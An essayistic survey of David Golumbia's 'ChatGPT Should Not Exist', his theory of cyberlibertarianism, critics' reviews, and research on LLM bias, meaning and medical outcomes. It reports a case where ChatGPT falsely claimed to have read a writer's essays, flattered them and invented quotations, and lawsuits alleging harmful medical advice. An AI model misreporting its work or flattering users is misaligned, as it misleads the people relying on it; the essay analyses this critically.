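# David Golumbia's essay "ChatGPT Should Not Exist" and its reception

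## David Golumbia and the idea of cyberlibertarianism

"ChatGPT Should Not Exist" is an essay by David Golumbia (1963–2023), an American scholar of digital culture. It appeared in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release. Golumbia argued that ChatGPT is harmful by design, meaning that its harms follow from its purpose and would persist even with better safeguards or better users. He connected the enthusiasm for it to cyberlibertarianism, a political outlook he had been writing about for years.

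OpenAI (2022) had released ChatGPT at the end of November as a free research preview. It was a conversational model related to the earlier InstructGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next word or piece of a word, picks one, and adds it to the end. It repeats this step to produce whole paragraphs, and no step checks whether the result is true. A model with only this training continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions, so OpenAI trained it further. According to ForkLog's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT, a chatbot designed for dialogue*, human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both user and assistant. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model toward the replies that people prefer.

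Before he began criticizing the technology business, Golumbia worked in financial technology in the 1990s, according to a tribute by the technology critic Paris Marx (2023). He taught English at Virginia Commonwealth University from 2010, according to the department's notice, *Community mourns the passing of colleague and friend, David Golumbia* (2023). His first book, *The Cultural Logic of Computation* (2009), is about "computationalism", the belief that society, politics and even human nature can be reduced to computation. In it he asked what happens when corporations, governments and schools adopt that belief as a working philosophy. In *The Politics of Bitcoin* (2016), he traced ideas popular among cryptocurrency's promoters back to the American far right and its conspiracy theories about central banks. *Cyberlibertarianism: The Right-Wing Politics of Digital Technology* came out in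 November 2024, more than a year after he died of cancer.

### What the word means

Golumbia took the term "cyberlibertarianism" from the philosopher of technology Langdon Winner, who used it in the 1990s for an outlook common in Silicon Valley that combined "ecstatic enthusiasm" for life lived through electronics with right-wing libertarian ideas about freedom and the economy. Golumbia's own definition centers on a narrower idea. In a 2022 reading from the manuscript, which Marx quotes, he described it as a commitment to the idea that digital technology "is, or should be, beyond the oversight of democratic governments."

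That sentence contains two claims, a factual one that laws cannot reach the internet and a moral one that they must not. In the book's preface, Golumbia points out that the two fit badly together, since nobody needs to forbid the impossible, and that enthusiasts switch between them. John Perry Barlow's 1996 "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", which Golumbia regards as the outlook's most famous statement, has both within two sentences. Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead, told governments that they were "not welcome among us" and that they had "no sovereignty where we gather". *The Internet Was Never Democratic*, a favorable DataEthics essay on the book, quotes both lines.

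Beyond this core, cyberlibertarianism includes a looser belief that computers make people free. In a passage that DataEthics also quotes, Golumbia argued that this belief leads to a paradox in which people become free by giving up the power to decide. If the mass adoption of computers produces freedom, then a society that values freedom must let computers spread and give up every means of steering them except the market.

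Golumbia wanted democracies to regain that power, and his preface lists licensing, heavy regulation and outright abolition among the ways they might use it. On this view, arguing that a commercial product should not exist is an ordinary political proposal, like arguing that it needs a license. Critics may still reject the proposal on its merits, but they cannot dismiss it by saying that technology moves forward whether anyone likes it or not.

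### How opponents of the right come to defend the companies

Golumbia worried less about avowed libertarians such as Peter Thiel than about people on the left. He complained in *Cyberlibertarians' Digital Deletion of the Left* (2013), an early statement of the idea for the socialist magazine Jacobin, that otherwise careful leftists side with libertarians as soon as computers are involved. He attributed this to vocabulary. When libertarians speak of "freedom", they usually mean freedom from regulation, for businesses as much as for people. A left-wing listener understands the word more broadly, approves of it, and ends up supporting a policy that serves the narrow meaning. "Open" and "innovation" work similarly. Once one side of a dispute has the label "open", people tend to stop asking what its policy would do, because few want to argue for "closed".

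Golumbia borrowed an image from Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics, to explain why so few participants notice. Mirowski pictured the free-market movement as a set of Russian dolls, in which people in the outer shells need not understand their connection to those nearer the center, and often must not. Golumbia considers cyberlibertarianism one of the outer dolls. Someone who sincerely campaigns for online privacy or free software may despise the politics at the center and still advance it by treating government as a greater threat than companies. The theory does not require a conspiracy, and in the preface Golumbia rejects the suggestion that the crowds who attack copyright online belong to a plot to enrich some hidden company.

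Golumbia's usual example was the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American nonprofit that campaigns and litigates over civil liberties online. In the Jacobin essay he contrasted it with the American Civil Liberties Union, whose positions rest on a stated body of First Amendment principles, and called EFF's constitutional principles "opaque". He also noted that Barlow had founded EFF with the former head of the software company Lotus and an early employee of Sun Microsystems. By Golumbia's count, six of its eleven board members in 2013 were overt libertarians, self-described entrepreneurs or corporate executives. He also cited a 2011 court case in which a rival privacy group said Google was paying EFF to lobby or consult. EFF denied this.

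The 2024 book also criticizes EFF's conduct. According to the summary in Publishers Weekly's *Cyberlibertarianism* (2024), Golumbia observes that EFF often denounces regulation as government surveillance but stays silent while private companies make money from users' data. The image of the Russian dolls applies to a donor who dislikes both kinds of snooping and gives money to protect "privacy". The organization spends the money on keeping the state out, which helps the companies that collect the data go on as before, even though the donor never agreed with them.

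Golumbia's evidence does not fully support this account. The Publishers Weekly reviewer found the material on "digital rights" among the most persuasive in a "hit-or-miss" book, but complains that Golumbia relies on circumstantial evidence, such as an EFF privacy campaign that matched Apple's marketing. He also suggests that Google led the defeat of the Stop Online Piracy Act, a 2011 bill against websites that host pirated material, without explaining how Google did it or how he knows. Golumbia would probably answer that the money behind such groups is hard to trace, and the reviewer grants this. But we would expect EFF's campaign to match Apple's marketing just as much if Apple were selling something that privacy campaigners already wanted as if EFF were serving Apple.

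Cory Doctorow, a novelist who has worked with EFF for over two decades and is one of the book's targets, makes nearly this point without naming Golumbia. In *Premature Internet Activists*, Doctorow (2025) rejects the claim that early internet campaigners were "useful idiots for tech companies". He supported Apple when it refused to break its own encryption for the FBI, because a defeat would have made it harder for smaller services to refuse, but he has attacked Apple at other times for trading away its users' privacy. EFF's record is also hard to reconcile with the charge of silence. It sued AT&T on behalf of the company's customers over cooperation with the National Security Agency (NSA), though Golumbia could fairly reply that the main target of criticism there was again the state. An episode of EFF's own podcast, with Doctorow as the guest, would have been harder for him to answer, since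 it welcomes antitrust action against the largest technology companies and blames the industry's lobbying for removing the old checks on them. To a reader of both sides, the claim that EFF and the companies have sometimes wanted the same laws looks sound, but the claim that EFF is a front for them does not.

### The reviewers' objections

The most hostile review of the book is Patrick D. Anderson's *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism* (2025), a long piece in the journal Logos. Anderson discloses that Golumbia had criticized one of Anderson's articles, on the ethics of Julian Assange. He calls cyberlibertarianism a "nebulous" ideology and lists those the book includes in it, among them Facebook, Google and Thiel, but also Wikipedia, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Internet Archive and the free-software pioneer Richard Stallman. Other critics distinguish activists from corporations.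 Anderson's example is Shoshana Zuboff, who sees the surveillance business as the threat and technically minded activists as people with an inadequate answer to it. Golumbia himself made similar distinctions in 2009.

Golumbia had answered the charge that cyberlibertarianism is "nebulous" long before the review. In *Ciberlibertarismo* (2015), the Spanish version of an earlier paper, he wrote that the slogan at the heart of the outlook is deliberately vague, and that beliefs can win adherents without being clearly stated. That seems right as far as it goes, since historians study nationalism even though it is vague too. The preface also does some of the sorting that Anderson asks for by ranking organizations by their closeness to corporate money, with EFF near the top and Wikipedia and Mozilla further off. Zuboff, whom Anderson presents as the better model, called the book "meticulous" and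 "discerning" in an endorsement reproduced by the bookseller Schweitzer Online. Though not an argument, the endorsement suggests that Zuboff saw no great conflict between the two approaches.

Golumbia's word "inchoate" raises a harder problem. He meant that leading cyberlibertarians often refuse to show their politics openly. Anderson replies that a critic who assumes this has no reason to read what they write, and charges that Golumbia mostly did not. The book discusses Edward Snowden, who leaked the NSA's surveillance files, for about forty pages without citing anything he wrote, although Snowden had published a memoir in 2019. The best defense is that Golumbia was studying effects, so a person's stated beliefs settle little. That defends his claim that Snowden's admirers helped the right, but not his claims about Snowden's own convictions, such as his suggestion that Snowden's lack of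 partisanship "may be more appearance than fact."

The book also contains plain errors. Golumbia cited *United States v. Moalin*, a terrorism-financing case, as evidence that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had done no harm. The article he cited for this is titled "Metadata Collection Violated FISA, Ninth Circuit Rules" (FISA is the law that governs foreign-intelligence surveillance). The court upheld the convictions, but it also found the program unlawful. In another passage, he attributed a ruling from one EFF lawsuit to a different one. Anderson reports checking dozens of sources across all the chapters and finding similar problems with almost every one. Nothing in the book answers this criticism, and readers should not rely on its account of a court case or a person without checking the source. However, the definition of cyberlibertarianism does not depend on those cases. Even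 Anderson allows that cyberlibertarianism may exist, and praises the chapter that argues against comparing the internet to the printing press.

Anderson also objects that Golumbia never defines "democracy", and that "left" and "right" in the book amount to "good" and "bad". *Lefties Contemplate the Pain of "Cyberlibertarianism"*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, had made a related complaint about the Jacobin essay, accusing Golumbia of misunderstanding what it means to be on the American left. The book's preface does contain working definitions, in which democratic power means legislatures, regulators and courts that can act on technology, and the mark of the left is a concern for equality. Golumbia's use of them is less consistent. He saw a fascist technique of recruiting across party lines when the journalist Glenn Greenwald praised a left-wing Democrat and a libertarian Republican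 for joining forces against the Patriot Act, but he called the two parties' cooperation on the Stop Online Piracy Act "the real form of cooperation in democracies."

The media theorist Alexander Galloway, a friendlier reader, also had trouble with the labels. In *The Uses of Disorder*, a review for the journal boundary 2, he accepts most of the argument and thinks Golumbia assembled "a mountain of evidence" for it. But he notices that Golumbia slides between "libertarian" and "liberal". Many of the people in the book are mainstream liberals and say so. Golumbia can include them only by taking "liberal" in the old sense that goes back to John Locke, which emphasizes individual liberty, private property and markets. Galloway finds this easy to accept for Elon Musk but much harder for Doctorow or the social-media researcher danah boyd. Golumbia warns in the preface that the word "libertarian"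 may mislead, and directs attention to whether a writer takes right-wing definitions of freedom and government for granted, whatever that writer's party. This test is usable, but someone has to apply it to each person in turn, and where Golumbia didn't, the evidence doesn't fully support the label.

Galloway also describes how Golumbia dealt with readers who would not be persuaded. People accept the evidence about Google but still like Gmail, and Golumbia came to treat this gap between evidence and belief as part of what he was describing. He was probably partly right, but the approach is risky because a theory is very hard to correct if readers' resistance to it counts as further support.

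### Artificial intelligence in the book

The book offers little to readers who come to it from the ChatGPT essay. Galloway says it omits any serious discussion of AI and guesses that this was for practical reasons, since the subject would have made a long book much longer. Neither Anderson nor Publishers Weekly brings this up. DataEthics applies the book's lesson to AI in a single sentence, describing it as one more technology that will not inherently improve the world.

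Galloway fills the gap with his own argument that current AI is "inherently cyberlibertarian" because it needs enormous amounts of supposedly free data, unrestricted by copyright or ownership rules. Companies invoke fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, so a principle associated with free speech lets them take other people's work without paying. This closely matches the mechanism Golumbia described, in which firms benefit from a word the public likes. But "inherently" is too strong, because a developer that paid for all its training text would escape the objection and could still build a chatbot. Golumbia's own case against ChatGPT was meant to apply to that developer too, since it also concerned what such a system does to the human practice of meaning something by one's words.

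## The argument that ChatGPT should not exist

This outline of Golumbia's argument does not draw on the essay's text. Golumbia argued that ChatGPT is harmful by design, that enthusiasm for it expresses cyberlibertarian values, and that this enthusiasm shows contempt for human meaning-making. "Meaning-making" here is the use of language to say something to other people and to understand what they say.

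These claims do not yet show that ChatGPT should not exist. Cars are also dangerous by design, since a heavy object can't travel fast without some risk, and most people still want them. The missing premises have to be reconstructed, and the most likely ones are that nobody can remove the harms and still have ChatGPT, and that the harms outweigh the benefits. Golumbia also has to rule out milder measures, such as a license or an age limit, that might keep most of the benefits and prevent most of the harm. He could avoid weighing harms against benefits only by holding that contempt for human language is wrong regardless of its consequences, as some people think selling organs is. The whole argument would then depend on the claim about meaning.

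### Which harms come from the design

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Stone and Stojnić (2026) examine the conversation closely in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. ChatGPT called one essay "a stunning piece" without having retrieved it. When Guinzburg asked whether it was really reading her work, it replied that it was and cited lines she had never written.

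The faults in this conversation have different causes. ChatGPT invented lines because a language model produces likely text, and a plausible quotation is likely text whether or not the essay contains it. Supplying the real essay makes invention less likely, but the model still works the same way. The flattery comes from later training on human feedback, because people often prefer praise, and a developer could reward something else. Letting ChatGPT accept links it could not reliably open, rather than show an error message, was a product decision. Only the invented lines clearly fit "harmful by design" in Golumbia's sense.

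The most careful argument of this kind concerns bias. Philip Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, starts from the purpose of these systems, which is to approximate the probabilities of human text. To do that well, a model has to pick up much of what people draw on when they write, including grammar and a rough knowledge of physics, but also racial and sexual stereotypes.

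Resnik, a linguist at the University of Maryland, illustrates the problem with three statements about nurses: a nurse is a healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is true by definition, while the other two merely happen to be true. There is nothing wrong with relying on the second, but it would be objectionable to take a woman at a party for a nurse because she is wearing a dress. In the training text, all three are just patterns in which words occur together, so on his account the model has no basis for telling them apart.

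Resnik argues that human feedback doesn't solve this because developers have to limit how much it changes the model. If they only reward approved answers, the model can drift into gibberish that happens to score well, so they also penalize it for straying from the original model, which contains the stereotypes. He compares the process to squeezing a balloon in one place, which makes it bulge somewhere else.

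How strong this is depends on what counts as harmful bias, and Resnik offers a formal definition. It compares two probability distributions over the model's outputs:

D( P(o | r_f(a)) ‖ P(o | r_n(a)) )

Here o is the output and r_f(a) is the model's internal representation of the input a. The term r_n(a) is the same representation without any information that it would be wrong to use, such as an applicant's race. D measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. (Resnik's accepted manuscript takes the inverse of this quantity. That looks like a slip, since a model that ignored race completely would then count as infinitely biased.) Under this definition, researchers can test whether bias is inevitable by trying to bring the difference close to zero without ruining the model.

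Karvonen and Marks (2025) did something similar in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, though not in reply to Resnik. They gave models résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender and asked whom to interview. Written instructions not to discriminate had worked in earlier, simpler tests but failed once the researchers added realistic details such as a company's name and a description of its culture. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 percent.

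The researchers next edited the internal activity of open models. They averaged a model's activity over inputs associated with each racial group and used the difference between the averages as a "direction" representing race. Then they shifted the activity for each new input to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 2.5 percent in every test, usually below 1 percent, and the models lost little of their general ability.

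The failure of the instructions supports Resnik, but the success of the editing is hard to reconcile with the word "inevitable". He could reply that people had to pick race and gender in advance, and that the method does nothing about a prejudice nobody has thought to look for. That is a good reply, but it replaces the claim that harmful bias cannot be removed with the weaker claim that nobody can be sure of having found all of it. The direction of the gaps is also awkward for him, because they consistently favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, which we would not expect from a machine that simply repeats old prejudices. The balloon analogy may fit this result better, if later training overcorrected, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

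Evidence about dialect is more favorable to Resnik. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in standard American English and one in African-American English. Three models rated the tweets for traits such as intelligence and aggression. They rated the African-American versions more harshly, and the gap grew when both versions were presented together, as they would be for an employer comparing candidates. Training a model to score both versions alike helped with some traits, but the gains did not hold up consistently in the side-by-side test. The models were small or older, so the results are weak evidence about the best current ones. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports hidden dialect bias in judgments about housing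 and finds that it extends to Nigerian varieties of English.

Direct replies to Resnik have mostly been informal. One reader of *Stochastic parrots extended* (2024), a post on the blog Language Log about the preprint, asked how an assumption could be inappropriate if the statistics support it. Resnik replied in the thread that even if some group defaults more often, a bank that refuses a loan on that ground alone is disregarding everything else about the applicant. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, doubted the premise that models cannot tell definitions from generalizations. His doubt seems reasonable. People write "male nurse" fairly often and "nurse who has nothing to do with health care" hardly ever, so text contains evidence that the first is an exception and the second is close to a contradiction. It also contains many arguments about which assumptions are unfair. Resnik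 grants that he has no proof that models fail to pick up such distinctions, but adds that a model's ability to state them would not show that it applies them.

Even if Resnik is right, his argument does not go nearly as far as Golumbia's conclusion. Resnik wants researchers to redesign language models so that they separate a word's stable meaning from its associations. He says bias is a fact about the models' design, "and designs can be changed." He also concedes that he had surprising difficulty finding systematic studies of harm outside the laboratory.

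### What the admirers' motives show

ChatGPT would be no worse if all its admirers believed that digital technology should be beyond the reach of democratic governments, just as a vaccine works equally well whether its investors are generous or greedy. The admirers' motives might still count as evidence. Much of the early case for ChatGPT rested on the word of enthusiasts, and it makes sense to discount praise from people who would praise any new computer product.

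Politics also makes Golumbia's second claim more useful to him than it first appears. If enthusiasm for ChatGPT makes it harder to pass laws about it, then harms that a law could easily prevent will persist, and it will matter little in practice whether the flaw is in the design or the deployment. But this supports regulation at least as well as abolition, since a country whose politics allowed it to abolish ChatGPT could surely also regulate it.

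Scott Aaronson is at most a borderline case of an admirer who holds these values. A computer scientist then working at OpenAI on ways to mark AI-written text, he took up Golumbia's question in February 2023, without naming him, in *Should GPT exist?* Aaronson gave "curiosity and wonder" as a central part of his reason for wanting the technology, which he compared to an alien of our own making and was eager to learn from. That reason has nothing to do with governments. But later in the post he asked by what right anyone could take generative AI away now that the world had tasted it, and warned that restricting technology requires government force, as in the War on Drugs. Golumbia would have recognized the tone. However, Aaronson did not object to the restrictions on nuclear weapons, and he was building a safeguard himself.

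Other admirers have practical reasons. Stone and Stojnić quote Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, who was pleased with GPT-5 because it found almost a dozen real camps when he needed one for his children on two odd days. That reason would count as a theory of the state only under a very stretched definition.

### Text that nobody meant

Golumbia's third claim makes most sense if text without a speaker has no meaning. That premise is also a reconstruction, but it has a long history. The philosopher Paul Grice held that to mean something is to intend to affect an audience by getting it to recognize that intention. A language model selects words by calculation and seems to have no such intention. In the 2021 paper where they called language models "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender and colleagues concluded from this that readers of the output supply the meaning themselves. They considered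 the impression that someone is communicating with the reader an illusion.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, think this view flatters human authors. Their survey of the debate discusses Bender but not Golumbia. They argue that people never had full control of language. Writers inherit words and their associations, and tools have shaped writers' thinking since the invention of writing. Authorship has therefore always been shared among people, language and technology, even before ChatGPT. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel also point out that Socrates made the complaint now made about ChatGPT against writing itself. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, he objects that writing seems to speak intelligently but understands nothing of what it says.

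For the positive part of their case, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel draw on the critic Roland Barthes, who located a text's meaning in its readers, and the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word gets its meaning from its differences from other words. A dictionary illustrates Saussure's idea, since every definition leads only to more words. If language works this way, a model trained only on text has what it needs to produce text that makes sense.

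Coeckelbergh and Gunkel are right that no author is fully in control, but this proves less than they suggest. Someone who writes "I'll pay you on Friday" did not invent English either, yet we can ask her what she meant and hold her to it. Nobody is answerable in that way for a sentence from ChatGPT unless a user or the company chooses to be. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel come close to this point when they recall Michel Foucault's suggestion that modern societies wanted authors so that they could hold somebody responsible. Without defending the companies, they observe that large technology firms now decide which texts and meanings to include, and they call for a democratic discussion of what is acceptable, which could end in a ban.

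Stone and Stojnić offer a better approach, which separates what a sentence means from what a speaker means by it. They imagine a doctor who wants to remind a child about school and sends "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse by mistake. The doctor didn't mean to tell the nurse anything, but the message still has a meaning, and a nurse who tests a patient at four can fairly claim to have followed it. In their view, ChatGPT's sentences have meaning in the same sense, because its words have the right history and the rules of English apply to them. Critics should welcome this view, because ChatGPT's assurance that it had read Guinzburg's essays can be false only if it means something.

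That seems correct, and it refutes the premise that text without a speaker has no meaning. Golumbia can give up the premise without losing much, because his subject was meaning-making, which people do with one another. He can accept that the sentence has a meaning and still complain that nobody was telling Guinzburg anything.

The accusation of contempt fits admirers of ChatGPT only if they think that human speech amounts to no more than what the machine does, or that nothing is lost when the machine replaces it. Train stations have displayed automatic announcements for decades, and passengers don't feel that anyone has insulted human speech. Judith Butler, whom Coeckelbergh and Gunkel quote and criticize, describes an attitude of this kind, a dream of proving that machines can do everything distinctively human and do it better. Butler says that the question of "what's living in my speech"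 then gets lost. Some enthusiasts do talk like that, but a parent looking for a summer camp with ChatGPT does not.

Aaronson in turn accused critics of contempt for ordinary users when they dismiss GPT as glorified autocomplete, say they know better than to trust it, and then want it shut down because everyone else will be fooled. Some critics may deserve this, but people can worry about deception without thinking that those deceived are stupid. Guinzburg is a professional writer, and it took her several exchanges to catch ChatGPT making things up about her own work.

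### From harm to abolition

Whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. When Aaronson wrote, a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT and, as far as he knew, it had killed nobody. He suggested that wonder should outweigh fear until the concrete harm reached "say, 0.001%" of what we accept from cars, power saws and toasters. He was speaking loosely, but the threshold is stricter than it sounds. Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and 0.001 percent of that is less than one death.

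Resnik puts the burden of proving safety on the seller. He notes that a drug company may abandon a promising drug because of laboratory evidence alone, and that in the United States even a toaster oven carries a safety label before it goes on sale. This standard makes Golumbia's conclusion much easier to reach. But it would keep a product off the market only until its maker showed it to be safe, which is different from saying that the product should never exist.

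Aaronson had two further objections to a ban. He could understand opposing GPT because it works too well, but found it hard to see how a defective product could also be terrifying. This objection is weak, since faulty brakes are dangerous because they don't work. His other objection, that a ban can itself do harm, is more serious. The activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world, but in his view they left it dependent on fossil fuels. Bans on leaded gasoline and asbestos were justified, however, and nobody knew in advance which example ChatGPT would resemble.

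By 2026 there was more evidence, and the evidence from medicine supported both sides. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit from a randomized trial, but better reasoning by students does not necessarily mean better health for patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, measured health directly. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians used a language model and 2.0 percent of the rest. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the model, but the margin of error ranged from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The researchers concluded that the model's help was safe and that any benefit was probably modest.

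Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed her schedule for coming off the medicine that kept her alive. Her death is not in doubt, but ChatGPT's part in it is the parents' allegation. If they are right, this one case would exceed Aaronson's threshold, at least on the American road figures. It would not show how often ChatGPT gives such advice, or how often its advice about medicines helps someone, so it cannot settle whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

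Supervision is a more useful comparison. In Kenya a clinician stood between the text and the patient, while in the lawsuit, by the parents' account, nobody did. If that explains the difference, the harm came from how the chatbot was deployed, and limiting such advice to supervised use would prevent it without giving up the benefit. The parents' complaint supports this reading, since they accuse ChatGPT of in effect practicing medicine without a license. Another suit, which CBS News reported in *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, does blame the chatbot's design for a death. But people who sue over a design usually argue that a safer one was available, and Golumbia's argument requires nearly the opposite.

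He could answer the medical evidence by saying that a clinic can use a specialized tool, so the benefit in Kenya, if there was one, doesn't depend on a general-purpose chatbot that anyone can consult alone at night about anything. Opposing the product is easier to defend than opposing every language model, but it still requires showing that open access does more harm than good and that no restriction short of abolition would be enough. People like Klein would also lose the small conveniences ChatGPT gives them, which are minor individually but add up across a hundred million users or more.

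## Where the essay was discussed, and who argued alongside it

Very little public discussion of "ChatGPT Should Not Exist" is on record. The only firm evidence is *The Problem With Cyberlibertarianism*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us from January 30, 2025, in which Paris Marx talked with the technology critic Chris Gilliard about Golumbia's last book. The episode notes list the essay under "Also mentioned in this episode" but don't include either speaker's opinion of it. The Nation, the podcast's partner magazine, has a page for the episode under the same title (2025), which describes only the book.

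Gilliard had written an article with Golumbia and was probably a sympathetic guest, but the conversation seems to have included some criticism. In *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism*, Patrick D. Anderson cites a moment ten minutes in as evidence that even Golumbia's friends had urged him to engage more closely with what his opponents said. Anderson is a hostile critic, and the advice was about how Golumbia treated his opponents in general. It also applies with some force to the essay, because the essay accuses enthusiasts of contempt, which is a claim about what they think.

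The essay is missing from several places where one might expect it. Marx's 2023 tribute appeared that September, when ChatGPT was less than ten months old and constantly in the news. Marx recommended an article on blockchain, the piece with Gilliard, the Jacobin essay and a journal issue that Golumbia had edited, but not the essay on ChatGPT. Marx was only naming a few favorites, though, and according to the tribute, cryptocurrency had brought Golumbia most of his recent readers. b2o's *Critique as Care* (2025), a special issue in Golumbia's honor, lists four contributions, on Bitcoin, video games, the private takeover of the public internet and a genre of online video called corecore. None has AI in its title, though the articles may still discuss it.

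Golumbia's absence is most telling in writing studies, the field that teaches and researches how people write, because some scholars there argue for refusing generative AI altogether. Fernandes and McIntyre's *Giving Voice to Generative AI Refusal in Rhetoric and Writing Studies* lists about forty works, including the "stochastic parrots" paper, Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* and Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism, but none by Golumbia.

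People may still have responded to the essay on social media, in seminars or on podcasts without transcripts. These are likely places for an argument about a new chatbot in December 2022, and web searches cover them poorly. The reviews of the 2024 book don't show whether people responded to the essay, since they are about the book. The evidence supports at most the claim that the essay did not become a standard reference, even for people who might have agreed with it.

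### Cyberlibertarianism applied to generative AI

The influence of Golumbia's broader idea is clearer. The literary scholar Lauren Goodlad applies it directly to generative AI in *Toward a Critical Theory of Active Language*. Goodlad's essay opens with Winston Smith starting his forbidden diary in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Goodlad contrasts that scene with a blank page in Microsoft Word in August 2025, on which the company's Copilot chatbot had appeared without Goodlad's consent. Goodlad sees this as Microsoft trying to turn a writer into "a generative AI user".

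Goodlad starts from Langdon Winner, from whom Golumbia got the word "cyberlibertarianism". In 1983 Winner warned against sleepwalking through large social changes as though they were technical updates. Goodlad pairs this with an opposite mistake, treating whatever technology companies do as a force of nature, and identifies it with cyberlibertarianism, quoting Golumbia's definition. In Goodlad's account, companies manufacture the inevitability of generative AI by spending trillions of dollars on it. Goodlad cites the antitrust writer Matthew Stoller's estimate that "between ten and twenty men" direct the spending.

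The fit is good but not exact. Someone can believe that AI will spread whatever anyone does and still regret it, or want strict controls for that very reason. Golumbia's definition also includes the view that governments *should* keep out, which doesn't follow from a belief in inevitability. Goodlad's own evidence complicates this further, since the companies have the Trump administration's approval and have considered asking for federal guarantees. Companies that want public money are not trying to escape the state, but they may still want to escape oversight, which is all the definition requires.

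*What's "Critical" about "Critical AI"?* (Sano-Franchini, 2026) discusses a better example, a 2025 proposal by House Republicans to bar states and localities from regulating AI for ten years. Elected politicians would have put a technology beyond the reach of fifty elected legislatures. Supporters could answer that Congress kept the power to regulate, but unless Congress used it, the practical result would be close to what Golumbia described.

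Goodlad also offers a theory of what people do when they write, which Golumbia's claim about meaning-making needs. Saussure separated *langue*, the system of a language, from *parole*, people's use of it. Goodlad argues that literary critics learned to study texts as products of the system and lost interest in writing as an activity. To recover that view of writing, Goodlad draws partly on the psycholinguist Herbert Clark, who describes language as actions people take when they want others "to recognize what they mean".

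This bears on Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's use of Saussure to explain how a machine trained only on text can produce text that makes sense. Goodlad, who doesn't mention them, denies that a language model is an instance of *langue*. The model is a statistical product that human workers have heavily adjusted, and it is closer to the linguist Zellig Harris's idea that you can learn a good deal about a word from the words around it. That doesn't refute Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, because the model's sentences still make sense. But it suggests that the activity may be lost, since a student who has ChatGPT write an essay skips it however good the sentences are.

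Goodlad asks literary scholars to learn how chatbots work, to defend reading and writing as the basis of thought, and to press for institutional support in teaching students about AI, but does not conclude that ChatGPT should not exist. A reader could accept nearly everything Golumbia believed about the industry and language and still go no further than these recommendations.

### Other early opponents of ChatGPT

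Some of Golumbia's contemporaries reached similar positions within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and nothing indicates that either side borrowed from the other. On December 5, 2022, users of the forum MetaFilter were discussing a ban on AI-generated answers at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. In MetaFilter's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans AI-generated answers* (2022), one commenter wrote that "the mere existence of these tools demeans us all" and that everyone building them should resign in shame. The comment, which collected 113 favorites, closely resembles Golumbia's complaint about contempt and suggests the feeling was already common among some technically minded people.

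Other critics that month blamed the builders' decisions. Mozilla Foundation's *ChatGPT, Galactica, and the Progress Trap* (2022), published on December 9, covers both ChatGPT and Galactica, a language model Meta had released for scientific work. It calls talk of near-consciousness a distraction from actual harm, which it attributes to choices the builders should answer for. This view is hard to reconcile with "harmful by design" in Golumbia's sense. If the builders chose badly, they could have chosen better, and the remedy is to hold them responsible.

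Dan McQuillan's view was closer to Golumbia's. HOLO's *It's Not Time to Chat with AI, But to Resist it* (2023) quotes a blog post he wrote after his 2022 book, *Resisting AI*. He called ChatGPT a bullshitter that makes baseless assertions with complete confidence "because that's what it's designed to do." He also objected to balancing every criticism of AI with its potential for good, arguing that the harms were proven and the benefits speculative.

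That last argument was reasonable in February 2023, but it depended on the evidence available then. By 2026, randomized trials, such as the one in Kenya, had measured what language models did for patients and students, with modest or mixed results. If Golumbia's argument rests on what ChatGPT does to meaning-making, it does not become outdated in the same way, because a successful medical trial would not address that complaint.

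McQuillan and Golumbia also differ over the state. McQuillan sees AI as a tool of austerity that governments use to cut services and automate how they treat the people who depend on them. By July 2025 he was advocating what he calls "decomputing", and The Nation's *Decomputing for a Better Future* (2025) describes his subject as a push by governments around the world to adopt AI rapidly at all costs. Golumbia wanted to return power over technology to democratic governments. If those governments are among the strongest promoters of AI, giving them more power might produce more of it. Golumbia could reply that they promote it because they have absorbed the technology companies' outlook. That may be true of some of them, but a finance ministry could also promote AI simply to save on salaries.

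*Challenging Tech's Imagined Future* (Gilliard, 2023) is the most interesting comparison, because Gilliard knew Golumbia's work well and published on ChatGPT only about three months after him. Gilliard's essay cites McQuillan on "bullshit" and Winner on the politics of technology but does not name Golumbia. It criticizes a tweet in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, looked forward to AI medical advisors "for people who can't afford care" and to students learning from ChatGPT. Gilliard read this as a plan to give poor people an unreliable machine in place of a doctor or a tutor.

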